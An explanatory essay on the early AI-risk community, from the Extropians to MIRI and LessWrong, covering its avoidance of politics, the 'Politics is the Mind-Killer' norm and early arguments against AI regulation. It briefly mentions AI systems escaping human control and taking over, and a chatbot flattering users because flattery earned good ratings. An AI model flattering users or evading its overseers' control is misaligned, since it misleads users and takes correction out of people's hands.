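# Why the early AI-risk community avoided politics, and whether that delayed AI policy

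## The first AI-risk community and its three attitudes to politics

AI risk is the danger that machines more intelligent than people will escape human control and do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The first people to organise around this danger met on mailing lists from about 2000, and later on blogs. They discouraged political argument, expected little good from government regulation, and thought a few technically gifted people would decide the outcome. Many of them now campaign for laws and treaties to stop anyone from building such machines.

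This early AI-risk community gathered mainly around a charity (the Singularity Institute), a blog (Overcoming Bias) and a forum (LessWrong), but its ways of thinking were older than all three.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped the community more than anyone else's, started out among the Extropians, a circle of futurists centred on California who wanted technology to free people from ageing, death and other biological limits. The philosopher Max More and his friend T.O. Morrow founded the circle's magazine in 1988, and its email list followed in 1991. The vast majority of members were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000) by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who shared much of their enthusiasm for technology but disliked their politics. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*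 (2002) cites a poll of the list from February and March 2002, in which 56 per cent of those who answered called themselves libertarian or anarchist. Hughes, who taught public policy, wanted the movement to embrace democratic politics and so had a motive to emphasise the libertarians, but the Extropians ran the poll themselves. More's own position was milder. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998) he expressed scepticism of "coercive political solutions" but favoured the rule of law, and by 2000 he denied that Extropianism was libertarian at all.

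The Extropians did enter politics when they felt threatened. Hughes reports that in 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced a political action committee, the Progress Action Coalition, to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against Greenpeace, the Green party and other opponents. So one of the earliest political efforts in Yudkowsky's circles aimed to protect AI research from restriction.

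On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Futurists used "singularity" for the point at which AI first exceeds human intelligence, and the Institute initially aimed to reach it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, so he saw little reason to wait.

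He gave up the rush to build AI in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realizing that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have ended in catastrophe. He concluded that builders should not proceed until they know it is safe. He also argued the point with other would-be builders, one at a time, and counted one partial success. The essay does not mention lawmakers. By about 2003, the Institute had turned from speeding up AI to making it safe.

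The Institute now needed people. Yudkowsky ran SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list on superintelligent AI and existential risk. In April 2003, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he told its readers that the Institute wanted "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. The book presumably became the Sequences, a long series of essays he finished in 2009. He published many of them on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and then used them as seed material for LessWrong, which opened in February 2009. The rationalists, the community that grew around LessWrong and its aim of reasoning with less bias, were therefore partly a recruiting pool for an AI project. In its own account of 2009, the Institute called the forum a key venue for recruitment.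 A forum meant to find and train researchers has more to lose from heated arguments, and less to gain from a large audience, than a movement that wants votes.

The Institute worked with small sums. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, a year after the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, more than the maximum of Thiel's match. The small scale of its finances is relevant to why the Institute did not lobby Congress in those years.

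Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, got involved late and was at first unenthusiastic. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director from 2011 to 2015, repaired the relationship, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, had given the Institute almost $15 million by June 2022. In January 2013 the Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Three months later, as it was becoming respectable, it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics.

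### Friendly AI, alignment and the intelligence explosion

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI built to have benevolent goals and to keep them. Keeping them is harder, because the machine he had in mind would rewrite its own code, and each rewrite could change its goals. He did not think engineers could add benevolence at the end. In the comments under his 2008 essay, he argued that Friendly AI research is simply AI research that has ruled out the unstable designs. Before anyone switched on such a machine, he wanted a precise definition of the goal, a proof (probably computer-assisted) that the starting system met it, and a theory of what the system would do when it modified itself.

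Alignment later became the standard name for the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The new term was also broader than Friendly AI, which suggested one machine built by one careful team. Every company with a capable system has an alignment problem, whatever the system's design. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training is misaligned in a small way. People worried about AI risk fear the same kind of failure in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

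An intelligence explosion, or hard takeoff, is a rapid rise in an AI's ability as it improves itself. Goertzel's essay describes the route that Yudkowsky proposed in 2000 under the name "seed AI". Programmers write a moderately intelligent program that can change its own code to make itself smarter, and each smarter version then makes better changes. If each round yields more than the last, or takes less time, the program could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks, but if the returns shrink, progress levels off. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The speed of a takeoff matters for politics because a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could do little during an event that lasts a month.

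### Three separate claims

*Political argument damages reasoning.* The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, but he held it earlier. In *Re: Politics + Posthuman Futures* (2002), he showed the Extropians how the moderator of an unnamed list, plainly himself, as he all but admitted, had stopped a political thread. He granted that politics affects the Singularity, and that one side might even be the best for it, but he objected to cheering for a side. He wrote that politics, seen from inside, is "a sport with teams", and that people with better ways to affect the future should not spend their effort on it, so his objection was about attention as much as reasoning. He treated other heated subjects the same way. In *Re: comparisons with other lists*, written in the same period, he saluted people who fight racism but said he would still cut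 off any discussion of it on the lists he ran.

*Government would handle AI badly.* This attitude was partly ordinary libertarianism. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky traced his own to childhood, when loving parents had harmed him by trying to direct a life they did not understand. He thought that governments do the same to citizens, and do it worst at the frontier of technology. The attitude was also partly about AI in particular. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), which announced Yudkowsky's first long treatment of Friendly AI, included a table of contents with minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside selective support.

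*A small technical team will settle the matter.* In a 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. People who expected the Institute to lose the race could still share the premise. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in the 2008 comments that his was one small group among many and would probably not finish first because it put safety first. Legg's own aim was to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because that one was "likely to be the one that matters". Another commenter asked whether $100 billion a year would get humanity anywhere. Yudkowsky replied that it could slow progress quite a bit.

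Yudkowsky held all three attitudes, which makes them easy to confuse, but other people did not. Goertzel had doubted the libertarianism since at least 1996, when he asked the Extropians, in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, whether the state was not itself a self-organised structure of the kind they admired. Yet in 2007 he became the Institute's director of research, and he led OpenCog, a small group's attempt to build general AI. More distrusted government, but he also rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts", which is as much an objection to a few programmers settling everyone's future as to a ministry doing so. Vita-More went into politics because she feared what governments might do. A moderator may even ban party quarrels because they want strict AI laws, since a proposal associated with one party is harder to pass.

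But the claims reinforced one another. Hughes noticed that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. If a self-improving machine is going to remake the world, nobody has to organise or persuade a majority.

### Party politics, policy research and policy advocacy

Judging what these people did requires separating three meanings of "politics". Party politics is the contest between parties and factions, which the SL4 rule was chiefly meant to keep out. Policy research is the study of what governments should do about AI. Policy advocacy means trying to get governments to do it, through lobbying, campaigning or public persuasion. American tax law makes roughly the same distinctions. A charity of the Institute's type may not back candidates and may lobby only within limits, but it may study policy freely.

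The start of policy work can be dated to 2001 or to 2023, depending on which activity is meant. Policy research goes back at least to April 2001, when 34 of the 740 kilobytes in Yudkowsky's draft dealt with policy. Advocacy can be dated to 2001, when the Extropians organised to keep governments away from new technology, or to 2023, when MIRI made halting AI development its policy goal. The purposes the Institute declared on its tax forms for 2000, 2007 and 2010 concerned building safe AI, doing research and fostering a research community, and none mentioned government.

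The dates up to 2013 below follow Timelines Wiki, apart from Yudkowsky's own date for his change of mind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | The SL4 mailing list opens |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| April 2001 | Yudkowsky circulates his first long draft on Friendly AI |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky abandons the plan to build AI as fast as possible |
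| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky explains why GiveWell will not recommend the Institute |
| January 2013 | The Institute becomes MIRI |
| December 2020 | MIRI says that the research push it began in 2017 has largely failed |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky calls in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs |
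| January 2024 | MIRI announces that policy and communications will probably rank above research |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| January 2026 | LessWrong carries *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post that links back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer* |

The Institute called for governments to stop AI development more than twenty years after its founding. The community's attitudes to politics came before that call, but this does not show that they delayed it. Without them, the same people might have gone to governments sooner, or a lack of money, members and public belief might have held them back anyway. Even if the attitudes did delay advocacy, an earlier campaign might not have done any good. The delay may have been wise, because a government that acted on AI in 2005 might have acted badly.

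## The rule against arguing about politics

Yudkowsky was already closing political threads on his mailing list in 2002, but the wider community learned its attitude to politics from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay of about 500 words that he published on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007. Many people later knew only the title, which is much simpler than the essay.

### What Yudkowsky advised

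He begins by arguing that politics decided who got allies, wealth and sex among our distant ancestors, and that being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. He says a modern argument about the minimum wage sets off the same reactions, although nobody is in danger. He cites no study for this and calls the evolutionary reasons obvious.

He writes that in a political dispute "arguments are soldiers." Once people know their side, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so as soon as a question has a party position. Someone might be right about the minimum wage and still be unable to admit that one of the arguments for their position is bad.

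Yudkowsky's example comes from AI. Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when someone assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. In his version of a standard puzzle from that field, all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The question is whether Nixon is a pacifist. (Textbooks usually say only that Quakers and Republicans "typically" hold these views, since otherwise the premises contradict each other.) The puzzle would work as well with a nonpolitical example. Yudkowsky thinks the Nixon example distracts students and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses, and he suspects that whoever chose it could not resist a dig at the other party. He adds in a footnote that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat.

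The advice is narrow. Anyone making a point about science or reasoning should take examples from outside current politics. A point about politics in general can use an old case, such as Louis XVI. When the subject is a current dispute, such as attempts to ban evolution from schools, people should discuss it without blaming a whole party.

He did not tell anyone to abstain from politics. He denied that the blog should be apolitical, and he called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". He objected to using politics to learn or discuss rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". Few groups could honestly claim that exception, and the word "individually" leaves readers to think about politics on their own.

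Yudkowsky himself wrote about regulation within two weeks. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (3 March 2007), he imagined a shop that sells banned products with labels warning that they may kill the buyer. Some libertarians say that a buyer who dies deserved it, and some supporters of regulation say that regulators can learn to choose in the consumer's interest. He thought both were trying to explain away the drawbacks of their own policy.

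He took this further on 15 March in an essay called "Blue or Green on Regulation?", using colours in place of real parties. In the community's summaries, collected in *[SEQ RERUN] Blue or Green on Regulation?* (2011), the Greens are right that an unregulated market will crush many people who do not deserve it, and the Blues are right that regulators are fallible, have poor incentives and are hitting a delicate system with a sledgehammer. Since both warnings are largely true, he argued, it is sensible to estimate the right amount of regulation case by case. One reader in 2011 reported the intended effect. His first thought was that regulation always makes things worse, but he then noticed that he opposed it because he thought it immoral to initiate force. Another reader told him that being rational should sometimes change the conclusion too.

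Read together, the essays of early 2007 teach people how to argue about regulation. They contain no case against seeking it.

### From advice to site rule

LessWrong had no written rule against politics when it opened. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a site for refining human rationality and does not restrict political subjects, though the surviving copy was edited after 2009. But the first of the fifteen sample posts it lists is *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. The second is Hanson's "Policy Tug-O-War", which compares policy disputes to a tug-of-war between two large teams. Hanson advised people not to add their small weight to either team but to pull the rope sideways, towards changes that few people are resisting. This is a strategy for influencing policy, and it would have suited AI law well, because hardly any politician then had a position on it.

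By January 2012 a taboo existed anyway. In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, a user called thomblake said he thought the site had unintentionally drifted from the original essay's intent, and that he might be one of the few people who had taken its message too far. Others agreed about the drift but liked the result. One pointed out that the essay had never been official policy, even on Overcoming Bias, and described the norm as a rising scale of penalties, with more leeway for people of high status. He said exceptions would be justified by events such as a bill before Congress to regulate Friendly AI research, or Putin promising to make cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) mandatory for all Russians. He would therefore have exempted AI law from the taboo, but he thought such a law about as unlikely as mandatory cryonics.

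In 2017, the relaunched LessWrong published its *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*, which list "hot-button political issues" among things to keep to a minimum, while threats and spam are off-limits. The stated reasons are that these issues spread fast, crowd out other topics, usually depend on passing news, and often score poorly on tractability and neglectedness. Users could still write anything on their personal blogs within the site. The guidelines quote Yudkowsky's sentence about learning rationality but leave out the exception that follows, for people who are already rational. Even so, AI regulation in 2017 was neither a crowded topic nor a passing news item, so a moderator would have had trouble excluding it under these criteria.

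In January 2020, before the American presidential election, the moderators warned in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* that they might hide posts about the election from the home page and other listings. They admitted that the essay had turned into a norm "a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". One reader, who could not recall a hard ban, guessed in a comment that people had been voluntarily following an implicit norm.

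A year later, in *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (January 2021), the moderator Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, gave the best account of how this happened. He argued that people remember about five words of any message, that not everyone read the essay, and that those who did passed on its title, which some heard as "politics == boo". He was unsure whether the resulting vague norm was good or bad. A commenter suggested that the slogan had also survived out of politeness, because it is easier to tell people that politics kills minds than to tell them that they aren't capable of discussing it.

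The moderators then made an exception during the pandemic. From December 2020 they regularly put Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly Covid updates on the front page, although these included calls to abolish the World Health Organization and the moderators conceded that the posts plainly broke the guidelines. They thought that readers' health was at stake and that many lacked good information. One user protested that this gave favoured members different rules, and added that AI safety is "also politics-related", though nobody kept it off the front page.

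Today LessWrong asks people to read a set of posts before they discuss politics there, and the 2007 essay is first on the list. Moderators still keep news-driven posts off the front page.

### Experiments on political reasoning

Yudkowsky offered no experiments, but psychologists have run many since, and the best known bears on his remark about level-headed scientists. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table and asked what it meant. Some saw results for a skin cream, in which 223 users got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. Users were more likely to get worse (25 per cent against 16 per cent), but the large number who recovered tempts people to credit the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers as crime figures for cities with and without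 a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column labels for half the participants, so the correct answer favoured the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers did better. On the gun question, partisans were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the least numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. Apparently the skilled participants did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer went against their politics.

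Later work supports the general bias better than it supports the link with numeracy. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and the figure was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) could not reproduce the link with numeracy, though Kahan and Peters disputed their result the same year. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023), using a large probability sample of Americans, found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

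Researchers also disagree about what the experiments measure. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that such designs cannot easily separate party loyalty from ordinary prior belief. A person with good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime should double-check a table that appears to show the opposite, and would do so even without any party loyalty.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky was about half right. Politics does bias judgement on both sides, and intelligence is at best a weak protection. But the effect is too modest to turn people into his "slogan-chanting zombies", or to show that politics in particular is a subject groups must avoid. The experiments also tested people interpreting a table of data alone, so they do not show what happens to a forum that lets political threads grow, which is what LessWrong's moderators were worried about.

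### Objections from inside the community

Rationalists have argued about the slogan for most of the time they have had it. When thomblake asked in 2012 for a looser norm and perhaps a special thread for politics, Arnold and others defended the taboo. The defenders predicted that a single political thread would lead users to label each other Blue or Green, and that these labels would then affect voting on every other topic. One worried that a visible political lean would drive away readers from the other side, until nobody was left to challenge the majority's mistakes.

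The user who raised this last worry also argued that in a democracy, arguments really are soldiers, because they help decide whether a person may do something or will go to jail for it. He imagined a Roman crowd wondering whether some birds are a sign that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions. Pointing out that bird omens are worthless would be accurate, but it would also get the heretics killed. His opponent agreed that anyone trying to change society should not antagonise allies, but warned that people who defend their allies' false claims for tactical reasons may come to believe them. Neither man was talking about AI, but both points apply to any campaign for AI laws. The campaign needs allies, some of them will say false things, and a group that prizes accuracy will find this harder to tolerate than most groups would.

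The slogan's tone also drew objections. Rob Bensinger's *Politics is hard mode* (2014) quotes Miri Mogilevsky, who said that people outside LessWrong usually met the phrase as a put-down in comment threads and not through the essay, which she liked better once she had read it. She asked why people trying to reason well should think about politics alone when they could consult each other. Yudkowsky answered that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to his meaning. He said he was suspicious of people who make conventional national politics their top priority, since large communities are hard for one person to influence.

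Bensinger wanted to replace the slogan with "politics is hard mode", a phrase from video games. He argued that difficulty comes in degrees and that admitting to it insults nobody, whereas "mind-killed" sounds like a diagnosis. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that driving with closed eyes is also hard mode, and that people would take the phrase as a dare. Someone whose judgement politics has ruined may never find out, unlike a player who fails at a hard game. As evidence, he gave his blog's traffic for 2014. A typical post on politics drew around 3,000 views, one on race and gender about 8,000, and one with his tag for rants he would regret about 16,000, roughly five times the figure for posts on rationality. These numbers come from one blog, but they are better evidence for the moderators' fear than the psychology experiments are.

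Another objection is that people who refused to discuss politics were planning to decide what a superintelligent machine should want. Any such machine would take power from every politician now in office. Yudkowsky's proposal for its goals, coherent extrapolated volition, was that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Someone would have to decide whose wishes count and how to weigh them when they conflict, which is the same question that electoral systems and constitutions exist to answer. The usual reply is that "politics" in the slogan means loyalty to parties and governments, and that LessWrong has always discussed political principles, often politely. This reply clears the community of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle who should choose the weights. A group that treats that question as philosophy may not notice that other people expect to vote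 on it.

*In Defense of Politics*, a LessWrong post, took up the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change comes only in a crisis, and that what governments then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Politicians in a crisis want to act but have not done the intellectual work, so somebody must do it beforehand. What Yudkowsky wrote does not forbid this, because drafting policy is research and does not require arguing about parties. But people who had heard only "boo politics" may have been less careful about the distinction.

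### How a rule about discussion could discourage action

Some later critics blame the rule for the community's slow start on AI policy. The rule only governed discussion on a website, so it did not stop anyone from writing to a senator, but it could have delayed policy work indirectly in three ways.

*The topic goes undiscussed.* People rarely campaign for ideas they have never heard anyone work through. There is decent evidence that the norm narrowed the conversation. A user complained in 2012 that a vocal part of the site treated even democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries as off limits, and in 2022 someone asked whether they could post about abortion policy without a flood of downvotes. Hiding a subject also does harm. During the pandemic, longstanding members complained that they had not known about the Covid posts at all. Still, users did write about gun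 control, abortion and the invasion of Ukraine. The evidence is weak for AI law in particular, because nobody seems to have treated it as a forbidden subject. The 2012 list of exceptions suggests that people instead thought such laws too improbable to be worth discussing.

*Politically minded people stay away.* The rule was partly meant to keep some of them out. *Political topics attract participants* (2015) argues that political threads make existing members argue worse and also draw in newcomers with the habits of mainstream debate, enough of whom could shift the whole forum toward those habits. Bensinger worried that "Boo politics" as a catchphrase would alienate people with the connections and diplomatic skill that a movement needs when it gets into trouble. Alexander replied that people who handle groups well are not the same people who argue a lot about abortion, and suggested looking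 for business managers, sports captains and people with nonprofit experience. Such people could help a community manage its own quarrels, but his list included nobody with legislative experience. Neither man had figures on who had stayed away. The Singularity Institute was also looking for brilliant programmers from 2003, so the community would probably have been short of political talent even without the slogan.

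*Political work loses status.* Some of the testimony for this is direct. Alexander preferred "mind-killer" to "hard mode" because it gave politics less status, and he thought that encouraging more politics was a bad idea. In 2011 a user advised rationalists to shut up and get rich unless they were working directly on existential threats, arguing that a few rich members would achieve more than any amount of preaching. One comment is titled *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*. The phrase "mind-killer" also spread outside the community. A 2012 post, *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, reproduces a newspaper column in which the libertarian Gene Healy quoted Yudkowsky to support the claim that politics makes people worse. Under the 2020 election notice, a reader regretted not having learned about politics earlier.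 Effective altruists reacted to political work in a similar way. When one of them posted advice on helping Democrats in the 2020 election, readers voted it down almost to zero within twelve hours, and the writer withdrew it.

Most of this contempt was for elections and parties. The user who told rationalists to get rich made an exception for existential threats, and AI was the threat most rationalists had in mind. The lost status could have delayed AI policy only if people saw lobbying for AI laws as similar to campaigning for Democrats. Some surely did, since people who think politics is mostly bunk are unlikely to want a career in it. But the comments come from people who chose to write them, so it is impossible to tell from them how many others felt the same, or how many of those would otherwise have gone to work in Washington.

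## Why the founders expected regulation to fail

The early AI-risk community might have seen no use for a law on AI even if it had argued freely about politics. The Singularity Institute published its reasons for expecting such a law to fail six years before Yudkowsky called politics the mind-killer. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent machine, includes a chapter on policy that argues against regulation and relinquishment and in favour of selective support. Few of the reasons it gives depend on libertarian premises, and most are claims about AI and about committees.

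### The case against regulation

Yudkowsky thought the most advanced AI projects would have the brightest researchers, who would also be the people most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. If Congress or a committee took the problem over, he expected it to enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible to its members.

Yudkowsky believed he knew which guidelines legislators would impose. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature in AI involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people. He called this the adversarial attitude because it presupposes a machine that wants to rebel. He wanted to build a machine that had no such wish and could repair mistakes in the goals its programmers gave it. It would treat their statements about its purpose as evidence of what they meant,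 so it could conclude that they had stated something badly. A legislator worried about rebellion would see this as a loophole and close it, and the law would then forbid the designs Yudkowsky considered safest.

He had no more faith in a review board of distinguished scientists. He conceded that a board that understood Friendliness less well than the average researcher could still help whenever one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he expected that to do more harm than good. He also asked why anyone would trust a committee with Friendliness when nobody would trust it to build the AI.

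Yudkowsky also doubted that inspectors could check compliance with a Friendliness law. The Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), had recommended that self-copying devices encrypt their blueprints so that a copying error would scramble the design. An inspector can check whether a device does this, but Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether programmers had been honest with themselves while explaining their goals to an AI. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could draft a law that a court could objectively enforce and that also guaranteed a safe machine. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how a project was going.

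He applied the same reasoning to his own work. He did not want Congress to enact the text of *Creating Friendly AI*, because he expected to improve the theory and because political influence would replace open argument about it. He turned to ethics only at the end, remarking that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person says it.

The argument that regulators could not check an AI's goals has held up best. Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and certify what goals it will pursue, so a law that simply required AI to be benevolent would still be unenforceable. The argument based on the skill of the best researchers was much weaker, because people who are good at building something are not always good at building it safely. Yudkowsky himself soon became a counterexample when he rejected his early proposals as catastrophic.

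Some LessWrong writers still defend the wider worry that rules will backfire. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of very short stories in which heavy regulation makes matters worse. It argues that proposing an AI policy without looking for its costs is closer to propaganda than to policy work.

### Why a ban looked more dangerous than the technology

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that "we" must relinquish AI and certain other technologies. Yudkowsky objected to the word "we", writing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might ban it. As computers got faster, AI would still come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of smaller factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement.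 He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing.

He did think bans could work on some technologies. A ban on human cloning succeeds if cloning stays rare, secret and expensive, but a ban on self-improving AI fails if anyone builds one.

Yudkowsky also thought the danger would grow with time. As computers improve, people need less insight to build an AI, because computing power can replace some of it, but they need just as much insight to make the AI friendly. He pictured the skill needed to build an AI as a slowly falling line, with the best research teams as peaks beneath it. When the line touches the highest peak, that team succeeds. If something holds the peaks down while the line keeps falling, the line will eventually touch many peaks of nearly the same height, including those of reckless teams. He guessed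 that humanity might survive ten competing top projects, but not a hundred. He thought a ban would also stop scientists from publishing on Friendliness, take every project out of public view and give the lead to people who cared least about safety.

On 30 April 2001 Yudkowsky put numbers on this for a correspondent who thought Joy was right and wanted everyone to wait until they were ready. He compared accepting a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe with trying a ban that had a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent. The overall risk with the ban is 59.4 per cent, nearly three times higher. He said people choose the ban anyway if they cannot bear to accept any such risk and so treat 20 per cent and 60 per cent as equally disastrous.

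The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on inputs he made up for illustration. With his risk figures, a ban is worth trying only if its chance of success is above two in three. If the careful team's own chance of causing a catastrophe were 50 per cent, that threshold would fall to one in six. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, which made the careful team look both safe and fast. Anyone who came to think Friendliness was much harder would have reason to reconsider bans, even if their opinion of governments had not improved.

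That left selective support, which meant speeding up the technology one preferred. Its great advantage was that it required no minimum level of political power. Each extra researcher or donor helps a project a little, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it wins. For an institute with very little money, this argument was practical as well as philosophical.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of a book on superintelligent machines, attacked this position on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. His first criticism in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003; SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation) was that the Institute neglected the political process. He thought the owners of the largest computers, more than their researchers, would decide what AIs valued, and that corporations would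 choose profit and governments power. He believed only a strong public movement, and an agency with the authority to monitor projects, could make these owners build AIs that served everyone. He compared the rules he wanted to those on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

That spring, the House Science Committee had debated "grey goo", imagined swarms of self-copying nanorobots, while working on a nanotechnology bill. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) named Brad Sherman and Chris Bell as the members who worried about it. Sherman later turned to thinking machines, and in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* he urged the best minds in philosophy, science, ethics and theology to work on the issue at once. Hibbard had noticed that testimony before Sherman's committee made some SL4 members worry about interference with research.

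Hibbard had warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that the good intentions and competence of governments should not be trusted either. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, so the danger lay in accidents. He argued that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could as easily give it values that represented all of humanity, while anyone who could not would get a machine that ignored their wishes. He therefore saw a fight over whose values to install as a fight over "who gets to commit suicide". He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them.

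He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied to each the next day.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence includes seeing long-term effects |
| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | It depends on computers and algorithms, and powerful organisations will learn the essential algorithms |
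| There will be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He never said so, and his book discusses how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can give an AI any morality they like | He never said that safe AI was easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | The public already expects this of officials who regulate nuclear power |
| On some choices that officials can understand, the public's interests conflict with the builders' | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

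The third assumption mattered most. Yudkowsky said his concern was with AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. If powerful organisations merely owned programs with large social effects, he said, he might write the matter off as ordinary politics. So his 2003 case against regulation did not extend to ordinary AI products, which he left to existing law. Goertzel made the same point on 23 May, when he told the list that government regulation and careful peer review were potentially relevant if AI arrived gradually. He thought much of what the Institute said applied better to a sudden takeoff. He expected something between gradual and sudden, which did not reassure him.

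Some of the argument was about democracy. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and she thought it absurd to trust them with the issue. Hibbard said the Institute's contempt for the public reminded him of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements claiming to act for humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery when they get power.

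On 26 May Hibbard answered the objections together. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and that an unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, so regulation was the least bad option. Some objected that officials were too stupid to regulate AI. He replied that government employees had included the physicists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince the regulators, as with any other dangerous technology. Others feared that rules would slow down only the law-abiding. He answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, and could not match what a government could spend. He admitted that a country might have no regulation, which he called "a disturbing problem", and could only hope that the world would become more democratic and cooperative in time.

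He also conceded that regulation would be counter-productive while AI consisted of experiments that were nothing like real intelligence. He thought the political drive for it would come when machines began to surprise people, which he expected to be decades away. So in 2003 the community's most persistent advocate of regulation wanted the Institute to admit that a law would be necessary and to help build the movement to pass it, but he was not yet asking for the law itself.

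### One enforceable regulation

The same day, Yudkowsky issued what he called "the challenge that has so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". He asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said he had heard many people call for regulation but had never heard anyone propose a specific one.

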